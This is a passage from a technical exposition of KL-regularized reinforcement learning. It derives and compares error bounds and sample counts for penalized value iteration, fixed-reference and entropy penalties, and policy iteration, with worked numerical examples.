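Geist and colleagues then analysed a much wider class of methods, covering every $m$, many penalties besides KL, value estimates with or without the penalty, and errors in the policy update. Their more general proof adds up the norms of the errors, so it loses the cancellation. If evaluation errors never exceed $\epsilon$ and policy-update errors never exceed $\epsilon'$, the loss averaged over all rounds is asymptotically at most $(2\gamma\epsilon+\epsilon')/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is the classical bound. For a penalty with a fixed reference, they called their bound "no better nor worse" than the one for unpenalised methods. They noted that a bound using the norm of a sum of errors, as in the analysis of Dynamic Policy Programming, is much better than one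 using a sum of norms, and left open whether that analysis extends to their framework.

### The bound with an average error and a linear horizon

Vieillard and colleagues answered this for value iteration with a KL penalty. Their Theorem 1 assumes that no value estimate exceeds $v_{\max}$ in size. Then, for every state and action,

$$0 \;\le\; q_*-q_{\pi_k} \;\le\; \Big|\big(N_{\pi_*}-N_{\pi_k}\big)\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\epsilon_j\Big| + \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{v_{\max}^\lambda}{k}, \qquad v_{\max}^\lambda=\frac{r_{\max}+\lambda\ln|\mathcal A|}{1-\gamma},$$

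where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. The operator $N_\pi=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$ adds up a quantity, with discounting, along the path that policy $\pi$ takes from a given state and action. Its weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the max-norm version is

$$\|q_*-q_{\pi_k}\| \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big\|\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\epsilon_j\Big\| + \frac{4}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{v_{\max}^\lambda}{k}.$$

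The inequality holds for any sequence of errors, random or not. Probability matters only for estimating how large the average error is likely to be. If each error has mean zero given everything that came before, the average converges to zero by the law of large numbers.

The more detailed version, for single states and actions, compares the average error along the optimal policy's path with that along the current policy's path. An average error that is the same everywhere cancels out because it shifts all values equally. Loss comes from overvaluing what the current policy does relative to what the optimal policy would do.

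A process with one state and two actions shows that the error term is nearly as small as it can be. Suppose the average error is $-e$ for the better action and $+e$ for the worse one, and the worse action's reward is lower by slightly less than $2e$. After enough rounds, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the worse action and loses almost $2e$ per step, or almost $2e/(1-\gamma)$ in total.

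Plain value iteration attains its worst case on a finite version of the staircase. The same errors would do little harm there with KL regularization, because both terms of the new bound shrink like $1/k$.

### How the proof works

The proof shows that the average of the value estimates satisfies the Bellman optimality equation up to the average error and terms of order $1/k$.

Let $S_k=q_0+\dots+q_{k-1}$ be the sum of the first $k$ estimates, so that $\pi_k$ is the softmax of $S_k/\lambda$. Define a soft maximum of this sum in each state:

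$$F_k(s)=\lambda\ln\sum_a e^{S_k(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

It is at least the largest entry of $S_k$ in that state, and exceeds it by at most $\lambda\ln|\mathcal A|$.

To evaluate a policy, the program needs the value of the next state. In this scheme, that value is the expected estimate minus the penalty, which is the objective of the policy update at its maximum. The maximum is $\lambda\ln Z_j$, where $Z_j$ is the sum that rescales the probabilities. Writing $\pi_j$ as a softmax turns it into a difference:

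$$\lambda\ln\sum_a\pi_j(a|s)\,e^{q_j(s,a)/\lambda} = F_{j+1}(s)-F_j(s).$$

Each new estimate is therefore $q_{j+1}=r+\gamma P(F_{j+1}-F_j)+\epsilon_{j+1}$, where $P$ averages over next states. When one adds up the first $k$ of these equations, all the soft maxima cancel except the first and the last:

$$\sum_{j=1}^k q_j = k\,r+\gamma P(F_k-F_0)+\sum_{j=1}^k\epsilon_j.$$

The KL terms have telescoped. The left side is $S_k+q_k-q_0$, and $F_0=\lambda\ln|\mathcal A|$. Dividing by $k$ and writing $h=S_k/k$ for the average estimate gives

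$$h = r+\gamma P\frac{F_k}{k}+e_k, \qquad e_k=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^k\epsilon_j+\frac{q_0-q_k-\gamma\lambda\ln|\mathcal A|}{k}.$$

Since $F_k/k$ is a soft maximum of $h$, this is the optimal Bellman equation with a mismatch of $e_k$.

The next step compares $h$ with the values of two policies. The soft maximum is at least the largest entry of $h$, and so at least the average of $h$ under the optimal policy. It exceeds the average under $\pi_k$ by exactly $\lambda/k$ times the entropy of $\pi_k$, which is at most $\lambda\ln|\mathcal A|/k$. This gives two inequalities:

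$$h\ge T_{\pi_*}h+e_k, \qquad h\le T_{\pi_k}h+e_k+\frac{\gamma\lambda\ln|\mathcal A|}{k}.$$

Bellman operators preserve order, so one can substitute each inequality into itself repeatedly. In the limit,

$$q_*\le h-N_{\pi_*}e_k, \qquad q_{\pi_k}\ge h-N_{\pi_k}e_k-\frac{\gamma\lambda\ln|\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)k}.$$

Subtracting eliminates $h$ and leaves $(N_{\pi_k}-N_{\pi_*})e_k$ plus the small entropy term. The constant inside $e_k$ cancels because it is the same for all states and actions, and $q_0-q_k$ is at most $2v_{\max}$ in size. Apart from the average error, the loss is therefore at most $(4v_{\max}+\gamma\lambda\ln|\mathcal A|)/((1-\gamma)k)$, which is smaller than the theorem's starting term.

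The theorem's starting term overstates the effect of $\lambda$. With $\lambda=10$, four actions, rewards up to 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the term is 59 after 10,000 rounds, while the expression just derived gives 4.1. The proof supports only a weak preference for a small $\lambda$, though Vieillard and colleagues read their bound as a reason to prefer one.

The proof also shows why the bound avoids the extra horizon factor found in plain value iteration. In plain value iteration, accumulated errors can keep successive estimates apart by as much as $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The latest estimate then violates the Bellman equation by about that much, and acting on it can multiply the loss by another factor of the horizon. With KL regularization, the differences between successive estimates average to $(q_k-q_0)/k$, so the average estimate violates the equation only by the average error plus terms that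 vanish as $k$ grows.

### What the theorem assumes

The program must compute the softmax policy exactly in every state. Vieillard and colleagues consider this reasonable for a linear value model with a limited set of actions, but not for neural networks. Their theorem has no term for policy-fitting error, while the weaker bound of Geist and colleagues does.

The value estimate must include the KL penalty because the telescoping depends on it. Leaving it out changes the next state's value from $F_{j+1}-F_j$ to $F_{j+1}-F_j+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{j+1}\|\pi_j)$. The extra term acts as an evaluation error. It is never negative, so it cannot cancel across rounds, and its average vanishes only if the policy changes less and less.

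The theorem covers value iteration with a single application of the Bellman operator per round ($m=1$). Vieillard and colleagues left the case of larger $m$ open, and full policy iteration needs a different argument. The proof also assumes a constant $\lambda$, a uniform first policy, finite sets of states and actions, and a new estimate for every state-action pair in every round.

The limit on the size of the estimates is the easiest condition to meet. It holds automatically if there are no errors and the first estimate is within the limit. When there are errors, the program can clip each estimate to the range from $-v_{\max}$ to $v_{\max}$ and count the change as part of the evaluation error. However, clipping can introduce a bias. If a true value is close to the upper limit, for example, clipping removes more positive noise than negative noise, so the remaining error no longer has mean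 zero.

The theorem does not bound the size of the errors. Vieillard and colleagues point out that it describes how errors spread through the rounds, but not how to keep them small. How to do that depends on the value model and the data.

### A worked example

Suppose a process has 2,500 states and four actions, so 10,000 state-action pairs. Rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, so no policy can lose more than 100. The program runs for 10,000 rounds with $\lambda=0.1$, and in every round each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.1.

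For a single pair, the average of 10,000 errors has standard deviation $0.1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.001$, but the bound depends on the largest average error over all pairs. With a probability of about 96%, none of 10,000 Gaussian variables lies more than 4.6 standard deviations from its mean. The largest average error is then at most 0.0046, and the error term is at most $200\times0.0046=0.92$. The starting term is $400\times113.9/10{,}000=4.55$, since $v_{\max}^\lambda=(1+0.1\times1.386)/0.01=113.9$.

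The classical bound depends on the largest error in each round. With 10,000 pairs, that error averages about 0.4. Multiplying it by the factor of 19,800 gives a bound of roughly 8,000, since the starting term is negligible.

| Bound after 10,000 rounds | Error term | Starting term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain value iteration | about 8,000 | below $10^{-39}$ | about 8,000 |
| Dynamic Policy Programming | 91 | 792 | 883 |
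| Theorem 1 of Vieillard and colleagues | 0.92 | 4.55 | 5.5 |

The row for Dynamic Policy Programming uses its asymptotic error factor and assumes preference errors of the same size. Only the last row is informative, since the others exceed 100. After a million rounds, the total would be 0.14 in the last row and still about 8,000 in the first. The table compares guarantees, and plain value iteration usually does far better than its guarantee.

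Averaging makes the starting term of the bound shrink more slowly. Without errors, the bound for plain value iteration falls below 1 after 986 rounds, because its starting term shrinks by 1% per round. The penalised bound takes about 45,500 rounds, and each further tenfold reduction multiplies the total number of rounds by ten. In the example above, the starting term remains the larger part of the bound until about round 245,000.

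The algorithm itself can be as slow as the proof allows. Consider a single state with two actions whose rewards differ by 0.0099, and suppose the first estimate overvalues the worse action by 100. Every later estimate puts the better action ahead by 0.0099, so after 10,000 rounds the worse one is still ahead in the sum by about 1. At $\lambda=0.1$ the policy takes the worse action almost every time and loses about 0.99 in total. Plain value iteration would have corrected the mistake after one round, because it keeps no record of its first estimate.

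Vieillard and colleagues saw both effects in a small simulation. Plain value iteration did not converge, but the penalised version did, and a larger $\lambda$ slowed its convergence. Larger values of $\lambda$ also made the curves slightly steadier, which the bound does not explain.

### From error bounds to sample counts

An error of 0.1 is small when values can be as large as 100. But if the program estimates the value of each state-action pair from one sampled next state per round, the standard deviation of the error can be of the same order as the horizon, $H=1/(1-\gamma)$. To count samples, theorists usually assume a generative model, which is a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. Let $\Delta$ be the acceptable loss.

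The bounds then give rough sample counts for each state-action pair, up to constants and logarithms. Plain value iteration needs an error of about $\Delta/H^2$ in every round. Averaging $M$ samples gives an error of about $H/\sqrt M$, so each round needs about $H^6/\Delta^2$ samples, and about $H$ rounds need $H^7/\Delta^2$ in total. Dynamic Policy Programming needs only one sample per round. Its bound multiplies the average error, $H/\sqrt k$ after $k$ rounds, by $H^2$, and the product falls to $\Delta$ after about $H^6/\Delta^2$ rounds. Theorem 1 multiplies the average error by $H$ instead of $H^2$, which reduces the count to about $H^4/\Delta^2$. This is $H^3$ times fewer samples than plain value iteration needs, or a million times fewer at $H=100$.

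This saving is relative to a program that draws new samples in every round and then discards them. A program can instead keep its samples, use them to estimate the transition probabilities, and plan with the estimated model. According to *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Kozuno, Yang and colleagues, 2022), such methods already reach the lowest possible sample count, which is of order $H^3/\Delta^2$ per pair, but they need more computation. Compared with these methods, the penalty reduces only the computation.

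The sample count of $H^4/\Delta^2$ applies to Speedy Q-learning, the limit of the penalised scheme as $\lambda\to0$. According to Kozuno and colleagues, Vieillard and colleagues gave it as a consequence of their theorem without writing out a proof. Ordinary Q-learning has a sample count of the same order, which is known to be exact, but that count is for learning an accurate value function. Finding a good policy is harder, because acting greedily can magnify errors in the values.

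Kozuno and colleagues removed the remaining factor of $H$ by proving that mirror descent value iteration, the scheme of Vieillard and colleagues with an optional entropy bonus, needs about $H^3/\Delta^2$ samples per pair. The improvement comes from a better estimate of the noise. The variances of the next state's value along a path add up, with discounting, to the variance of the total reward, which cannot exceed about $H^2$. The discounted sum of the standard deviations is therefore at most $\sqrt{2H^3}$, or 1,414 at $H=100$. The rough count above uses 10,000 because it assumes that the next state's value is as uncertain as possible at every step.

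Their result holds only for small target losses, and the limit depends on which policy the program uses at the end:

| Final policy | Penalties | Largest $\Delta$ covered | At $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle through the stored policies, newest first | KL and entropy | $1/\sqrt H$ | 0.1 |
| Last policy | KL and entropy | $1/H$ | 0.01 |
| Last policy | KL only | $1/H^2$ | 0.0001 |

With rewards between −1 and 1, values at $\gamma=0.99$ range from −100 to 100, so even an error of 0.1 is a demanding target. Kozuno and colleagues say the range of target errors their guarantee covers is one of the narrowest among the optimal methods, and they don't know whether the limit comes from the algorithm or from their proof. They omitted the proof for the KL-only case.

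The entropy bonus helps here because it makes the slow starting term fade faster. With only the KL penalty, the program needs about $H^2/\Delta$ rounds before its first estimates stop mattering. With the bonus, each round keeps only a share $\beta$ of the old average, so $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. For the last policy, Kozuno and colleagues set $\beta=1-(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 0.9999 at $\gamma=0.99$. The program then runs about $H^2$ rounds with about $H/\Delta^2$ samples per pair in each. More samples per round make each estimate less noisy, which extends the range of target losses. In the analysis, both penalty strengths go to zero while $\beta$ stays fixed, so the policy is greedy on the fading average.

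Kozuno and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing the KL-only version with Q-learning on 100 randomly generated decision processes with $\gamma=0.9$. The KL-only version needed up to ten times fewer samples to reach a loss of 0.001, which matches one factor of $H$. Q-learning can also gain this factor without a KL penalty. They cite a proof that it reaches the optimal order for an accurate value function if it averages its successive estimates.

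### Restarting the average

Jia and Lan (2026) handle the slow start differently in *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*. Each round of their basic method makes a KL-penalised policy update and then applies the Bellman operator once, without the KL penalty in the value. With known transition probabilities and costs between 0 and 1, the method reaches a loss of $\Delta$ after about $2H^2/\Delta$ rounds. This is the same $1/k$ rate as in Theorem 1, so leaving the penalty out of the value estimate does not harm convergence when there are no errors. The proof relies on starting from the most pessimistic estimate, after which the estimated costs can only fall.

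They then divide the run into blocks of $4H$ rounds. At the start of each block, the method keeps its value estimate, resets the reference policy to uniform and halves $\lambda$. Each block halves the bound on the loss, so the convergence is geometric again. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\Delta=0.01$, the method needs 14 blocks of 400 rounds, or 5,600 rounds, instead of two million. Ordinary value iteration needs only 917 rounds if it also starts from the most pessimistic estimate, because its loss after $k$ rounds is then at most $100\times0.99^k$.

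Restarting also discards the old sum, so noise can cancel only within a block. For sampled transitions, Jia and Lan therefore add variance reduction, which lowers the noise in each estimate. Their method needs about $H^3/\Delta^2$ samples per pair, the same order as mirror descent value iteration. If the problem includes a strongly convex penalty, such as an entropy term, the count becomes $H^5/\Delta$, which is lower than the first count only when $\Delta$ is below $1/H^2$, or 0.0001 at $\gamma=0.99$. The loss is then measured on the penalised problem.

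Jia and Lan also bound the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the final one, which earlier sampling-based value iteration methods did not do. They want the final policy to keep some probability on the best actions, so that later training can still find them. With known transition probabilities, the bound is $2H\ln|\mathcal A|$. For four actions at $\gamma=0.99$ this is 277, which guarantees the best action a probability of only about $10^{-120}$. Later training would never sample an action that rare, so the guarantee has little practical value at this horizon unless the actual divergence is far below the bound.

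The analysis also covers a simulator with slightly wrong transition probabilities. If the absolute errors in these probabilities add up to at most 0.01 for each state and action, the bound on the loss rises by up to $2\gamma H^2\times0.01$. This is 198 at $\gamma=0.99$, where the loss cannot exceed 100. More samples from the simulator do not reduce this term, because they all come from the same wrong probabilities.

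## What changes when a fixed reference or an entropy bonus is added?

Adding a second penalty, on distance from a fixed reference policy, gives old value estimates less and less weight in the average. Recent errors then cancel only in part, which leaves an error floor, but the effect of a bad start also fades sooner. The fixed reference has a further benefit unrelated to averaging, which is that small errors in the values cause very little loss on the penalised objective, because that loss depends on the square of the errors.

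### The update with both penalties

Let $\mu$ be the fixed reference, for example a base model. In each state, the new policy maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,q_k(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu).$$

An entropy bonus is the case of a uniform $\mu$, since $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ then equals $\ln|\mathcal A|-\mathcal H(\pi)$. Collecting the logarithms, as with a single penalty, gives

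$$\pi_{k+1} \;\propto\; \pi_k^{\beta}\,\mu^{1-\beta}\,e^{q_k/(\lambda+\tau)}, \qquad \beta=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\tau}.$$

The update moves the old log-probabilities a fraction $1-\beta$ of the way back to the reference, then adds the new estimate. If the first policy is $\mu$ itself, substituting the formula into itself gives

$$\pi_{k+1} \;\propto\; \mu\,\exp\Big(\frac{h_k}{\tau}\Big), \qquad h_k=(1-\beta)\sum_{j=0}^{k}\beta^{k-j}q_j.$$

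The average $h_k$ is now exponentially weighted. With $\lambda=9\tau$, the averaging weight $\beta$ is 0.9, so the latest estimate has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the next 8.1%. The seven most recent estimates together have just over half the weight.

Each estimate is multiplied by $\beta^{k-j}/(\lambda+\tau)$. As $\tau$ goes to zero, this factor becomes $1/\lambda$ for every round, which gives the plain sum again. When $\lambda=0$, the factor is zero for every round except the latest, and the policy is $\mu\,e^{q_k/\tau}$. A fixed-reference penalty alone therefore does not average the estimates across rounds, however strong it is.

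The fixed reference also limits how confident the policy can become. With only a previous-policy penalty, an error that keeps the same sign pushes the log-odds further in every round. With both penalties, the log-odds settle at their reference value plus the average estimated difference divided by $\tau$. For example, if the worse of two actions has an estimated value 0.1 higher than the other in every round, then with $\tau=0.1$ and a uniform reference, the worse action's probability approaches 73%.

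### The bound for both penalties

Vieillard and colleagues cover this case in their Theorem 2, again for value iteration with exact policy updates. The benchmark is the regularized problem, in which the decision-maker also pays $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu)$ at every step. They state the theorem for an entropy bonus. Let $q_*^\tau$ and $q_\pi^\tau$ be the optimal values and the values of $\pi$ in that problem, and let $E_j=(1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{j}\beta^{j-i}\epsilon_i$ be the moving average of the evaluation errors. Then

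$$\|q_*^\tau-q_{\pi_{k+1}}^\tau\| \;\le\; \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big((1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma^{k-j}\|E_j\|\Big) + 2\Big(1+\frac{1-\beta}{1-\gamma}\Big)v_{\max}^\tau\sum_{j=0}^{k}\gamma^{k-j}\beta^{j},$$

where $v_{\max}^\tau=(r_{\max}+\tau\ln|\mathcal A|)/(1-\gamma)$. The published statement lacks the 2 in front of the starting term, but the proof produces it.

Without errors, the policy converges to the optimum of the regularized problem. With errors, the bound keeps the classical form, with its squared horizon and discounted sum of norms, but each norm is of a moving average of the errors. At $\beta=0$ the moving average is just the latest error, so the theorem provides no support for using an entropy bonus alone. Vieillard and colleagues note that people use one for other reasons, such as exploration.

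A short calculation shows where the square comes from. Let $G_k(s)=\tau\ln\sum_a\mu(a|s)\,e^{h_k(s,a)/\tau}$ be the soft maximum of the average. If the value estimate includes both penalties, the next state's value is $(G_k-\beta G_{k-1})/(1-\beta)$, so

$$q_{k+1}=r+\gamma P\,\frac{G_k-\beta G_{k-1}}{1-\beta}+\epsilon_{k+1}.$$

Now let $D_k=h_k-r-\gamma PG_{k-1}$. Inserting $q_{k+1}$ into $h_{k+1}=\beta h_k+(1-\beta)q_{k+1}$ gives $D_{k+1}=\beta D_k+(1-\beta)\epsilon_{k+1}$. Apart from a fading trace of the start, $D_k$ is therefore the moving average $E_k$, and

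$$h_{k+1}=r+\gamma PG_k+E_{k+1}.$$

This is ordinary value iteration on the regularized problem, with $h$ as the value estimate and $E$ as its error, so the error bound again contains both factors of the horizon.

When $\beta$ is very close to 1, the same recursion gives a better bound than the theorem. The average then changes by only $(1-\beta)(q_{k+1}-h_k)$ per round, which is at most $2(1-\beta)v_{\max}^\tau$ if no estimate exceeds $v_{\max}^\tau$ in size. It therefore nearly solves the regularized Bellman equation, and the argument for a single penalty applies. Once the start has faded, the loss is at most

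$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\|E_{k+1}\|+2(1-\beta)\,v_{\max}^\tau\Big),$$

with a single factor of the horizon on the error.

*StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) states a bound with the same moving averages, but for value estimates that include the entropy bonus and not the KL penalty. For value iteration as the paper defines it, the bound fails for some error sequences. One example has a single state, two actions and zero reward, with errors of $+e$ and $-e$ that swap between the actions every round. At a small $\tau$, the policy always picks the action whose latest error was positive, so each new estimate carries over an extra $e$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=0.9$, the estimates rise to about $99e$, while the bound is about $5.3e$. Including the KL penalty would have prevented this rise by subtracting from the estimates each time the policy switched actions.

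### A lower floor or faster progress

Suppose the errors are independent from round to round with variance $\sigma^2$. The squared weights in $E_k$ then add up to

$$(1-\beta)^2\,(1+\beta^2+\beta^4+\dots)=\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta},$$

and the variance of the moving average approaches this fraction of $\sigma^2$. At $\beta=0.9$ the fraction is 0.053, the same as for a plain average of 19 rounds. Vieillard and colleagues use the simpler and looser limit $1-\beta$. However long the program runs, the variance stays at this level, whereas under a previous-policy penalty alone it falls towards zero. A persistent error passes through the moving average at full size, because the weights add up to 1.

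The table applies this to two examples used earlier. In one, two actions differ in value by 0.1 and each estimate has noise of standard deviation 1. In the other, a process has 10,000 state-action pairs, $\gamma=0.99$ and noise of standard deviation 0.1.

| $\beta$ | Share of the variance that remains | Two actions: long-run chance of a wrong ranking | 10,000 pairs: floor in Theorem 2 | Rounds until an estimate has 1% of its first weight |
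|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 47% | about 8,000 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.053 | 38% | about 1,800 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.0050 | 16% | about 570 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 0.00050 | 0.08% | about 180 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 0.00005 | below $10^{-20}$ | about 57 | 46,050 |

No policy can lose more than about 100 in the second example, so Theorem 2's bound is informative only when $\beta$ is above roughly 0.9997. The bound with a single horizon factor gives 4.6 at $\beta=0.9999$, which means that much of the floor in the last row comes from looseness in the proof.

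The last column shows the drawback of a low floor, which is that a large $\beta$ keeps the estimates of early, poor policies in the average for longer. This effect is small as long as $\beta$ does not exceed $\gamma$. Davey and colleagues point out that the sum in the starting term is at most $(k+1)\max(\gamma,\beta)^k$, so the penalty reduces the rate of convergence only once $\beta>\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, setting $\beta=0.99$ removes 99.5% of the variance while the starting term still shrinks by nearly 1% per round.

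A larger $\beta$ can still be worthwhile when the noise is strong. With one sampled next state per round, Kozuno and colleagues put the moving average of the errors at roughly $H\sqrt{1-\beta}$, where $H$ is the horizon. For $H=100$, this is 10 at $\beta=0.99$ and 1 at $\beta=0.9999$. They use $\beta=0.9999$ for the last policy and $\beta=\gamma=0.99$ when the program finally cycles through its stored policies.

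Vieillard and colleagues illustrated this trade-off on 100 randomly generated Markov decision processes, each with 30 states and four actions, at $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.001$. In each of 800 iterations, they sampled one next state for every state-action pair. Runs with a higher $\beta$ ended closer to the optimum but improved more slowly at first.

The policy that solves the regularized problem usually does not have the highest reward. With a uniform reference, its reward falls short by at most $\tau\ln|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1.4 for four actions at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\tau=0.01$. With another reference, $\ln|\mathcal A|$ is replaced by the largest value of $\ln(1/\mu(a|s))$ over the optimal actions. If the reference gives an action a probability of one in a million, this logarithm is 13.8, ten times its value for four equally likely actions.

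When high reward is the only goal, this bias can be made as small as desired. Apart from $v_{\max}^\tau$, the right side of Theorem 2 depends on the penalties only through $\beta$, so Vieillard and colleagues suggest using a very small $\tau$ and reducing $\lambda$ in proportion, which keeps $\beta$ fixed. There is no reason to remove the bias if the policy is meant to stay near the reference, because the regularized optimum is then the goal.

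### Why small errors cost so little on the penalised objective

Suppose a one-step problem has true values $q$ and the program acts on $q+f$, where $|f|\le\epsilon$ for every action. A greedy program can lose up to $2\epsilon$. With a fixed-reference penalty, the best policy is $\pi_*\propto\mu\,e^{q/\tau}$, and the program's policy is $\hat\pi\propto\mu\,e^{(q+f)/\tau}\propto\pi_*e^{f/\tau}$. By the same rewriting that gave the single-penalty update, the penalised objective for any policy $\pi$ equals a constant minus $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_*)$, so the program's loss is $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_*)$.

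To see its size, introduce the error gradually, with the policies $\pi_t\propto\pi_*e^{tf/\tau}$ for $t$ from 0 to 1. Differentiating the KL divergence along this path and integrating gives

$$\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_*)=\frac1\tau\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(f)\,dt\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\tau}.$$

The variance is over actions, so an error that is the same for every action causes no loss. For other errors, the loss is quadratic in the error because the penalised objective has zero gradient at its maximum. At $\tau=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$ the bound is 0.0005, compared with 0.02 for the greedy program. It is smaller than the greedy bound whenever $\epsilon<4\tau$.

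A small estimation error lowers the penalised objective roughly in proportion to the square of the error, but it lowers the expected reward roughly in proportion to the error itself. Suppose two actions have values of 0.1 and 0, the reference is uniform and $\tau=0.1$. The policy that maximises the penalised objective takes the better action 73.1% of the time. If the estimates understate the gap by 0.01, the share falls to 71.1%. The expected reward drops by 0.0020, but the penalised objective drops by only 0.0001 because the policy is also closer to the reference. Doubling the error doubles the loss in expected reward to about 0.0041 and quadruples the loss in the penalised objective to about 0.0004.

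This benefit compounds with averaging. In a one-step problem with fresh errors that are small compared with $\tau$, the expected long-run loss is at most about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}\cdot\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.9$, averaging cuts the expected loss by a factor of 19. Theorem 2 gives a factor of only 4.4 because it is linear in the size of the averaged error.

### Sample counts for the regularized problem

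Over many steps, the loss from a state is $\tau$ times the discounted sum of $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi_*)$ along the learned policy's path. An error of at most $\epsilon$ in the optimal values therefore causes a loss of at most $H\epsilon^2/(2\tau)$. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) determined how many samples this saves.

Liu's setting is a finite process with known rewards and a simulator for the transitions. The program draws $N$ next states for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities and solves the regularized problem for the estimated process. Up to constants and logarithms, and once $N$ exceeds about $H$, the loss is at most

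$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{H^3/N},\;H^3/(\tau N)\Big\}.$$

Reducing the loss to $\Delta$ then takes about $H^3/(\Delta\max\{\Delta,\tau\})$ samples per pair. For $\Delta$ below $\tau$, this is $H^3/(\Delta\tau)$, compared with $H^3/\Delta^2$ without the penalty. At $\tau=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.01$, the penalty reduces the number of samples tenfold. Liu also proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate, even one that uses earlier samples to choose where to sample next, as long as $\Delta$ is below the order of $\min\{H,H^2/\tau\}$.

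Jia and Lan's earlier count of order $1/\Delta$ grew as $H^5$. Inserting the usual value error of $\sqrt{H^3/N}$ into the bound $H\epsilon^2/(2\tau)$ gives $H^4$, because the bound uses the worst error at every step. A Bellman equation links the errors at successive states, and Liu used it to bound their sum along the path, which removes the extra factor of $H$. In simulations of the hardest case, with $H$ between 20 and 320, the loss grew like $H^{3.02}$.

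The cubic growth comes from transitions that the process visits repeatedly, because the same estimation error enters the value each time. When Liu unrolled the loops so that no state could recur, the growth fell to about $H^2$. The loss on randomly generated processes was several orders of magnitude below the worst case.

None of this helps someone who wants the unpenalised optimum. To keep the bias below $\Delta$ with a uniform reference, $\tau$ must be about $\Delta/(H\ln|\mathcal A|)$, which is smaller than $\Delta$, so the count returns to $H^3/\Delta^2$. A strong enough penalty makes data unnecessary, because the reference itself loses at most $H^3/(8\tau)$, or 0.125 in a one-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\tau=1$.

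### Fixed datasets and models that cannot fit

Liu's program can sample every state-action pair. In *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) instead study Q-learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes, each $H$ steps long, in a process with $S$ states and $A$ actions. They assume that the data cover the regularized optimal policy, meaning that this policy visits no pair more than $C$ times as often as the policy that produced the data.

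Their first algorithm replaces the maximum in Q-learning with the soft maximum and changes little else. Its sample count is of order $1/\Delta$ but includes the factor $e^{H(H+1)/\tau}$. At $H=10$ and $\tau=1$ this factor is about $10^{48}$, so the guarantee has no practical value. Raising $\tau$ to the order of $H^2$ would keep the factor bounded, but the policy would then barely differ from the reference policy.

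The second algorithm subtracts from each estimate a margin that shrinks as data for that state-action pair accumulate, and it never lets an estimate fall. The estimates then stay below the true values with high probability, and the proof no longer has the exponential factor. The count becomes $H^7SAC/(\tau\Delta)$, up to constants and logarithms. For offline learning without a penalty, the best possible count is of order $H^4SC/\Delta^2$. The counts are for different objectives, but because of the high power of $H$, the faster rate gives a lower count only when $\Delta$ is very small. Hao and colleagues do not show that $H^7$ is necessary.

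More data do not help when the value model cannot represent the true values. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, let $\zeta$ be the largest error, over all states and actions, of the best model in the program's class. In one-step problems, they bound the total loss over $T$ rounds by a constant times

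$$\frac1\tau\Big(d\,\ln\frac{NT}{\delta}+T\zeta^2\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of models in the class, $d$ measures how hard the class is to explore, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The first part grows only slowly with $T$. The second leaves a loss of order $\zeta^2/\tau$ in every round, which is an error floor from persistent error. At $\zeta=0.01$ and $\tau=0.1$ it is of order 0.001. For episodes of $H$ steps the floor is of order $H^3\zeta^2/\tau$ per episode, so it rises steeply with length.

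These guarantees hold for programs that add a bonus to uncertain estimates. The bonus must include $\zeta$, so its value must be known. If it is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running versions with different guesses under a procedure that selects among them. The bound also requires $\zeta$ to hold for every state and action, including those the program rarely visits. Finally, the reward noise must not have heavy tails. Hong and colleagues caution that when very large reward errors are too common, as they are under heavy tails, a KL penalty alone may not protect the policy.

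## Does the averaging hold for full policy iteration?

Averaging past estimates also helps policy iteration, but the guarantees are weaker than for value iteration. One line of work proves that errors partly cancel in the average performance of all the policies in a run. Another bounds the loss of the latest policy by a moving average of errors, if the method also uses an entropy bonus. Other papers assume only a maximum error size, so their bounds are best with no penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

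### What links one estimate to the next

In both methods the policy is a softmax of the sum of all estimates, so the errors enter it in the same way, but the estimates measure different things. The proof for value iteration uses a telescoping sum to show that the average estimate nearly satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. The sum telescopes only because each estimate comes from the previous one by a single Bellman step.

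In policy iteration, the estimate in round $k$ is $q_k=q_{\pi_k}+\epsilon_k$, the value of the current policy plus an error. Its next-state values come from following $\pi_k$ forever and do not depend on $q_{k-1}$, so the sum does not telescope. The average estimate combines the values of many different policies, and it need not come close to satisfying the optimality equation. Vieillard and colleagues therefore left open every case in which the algorithm applies the Bellman operator more than once per round.

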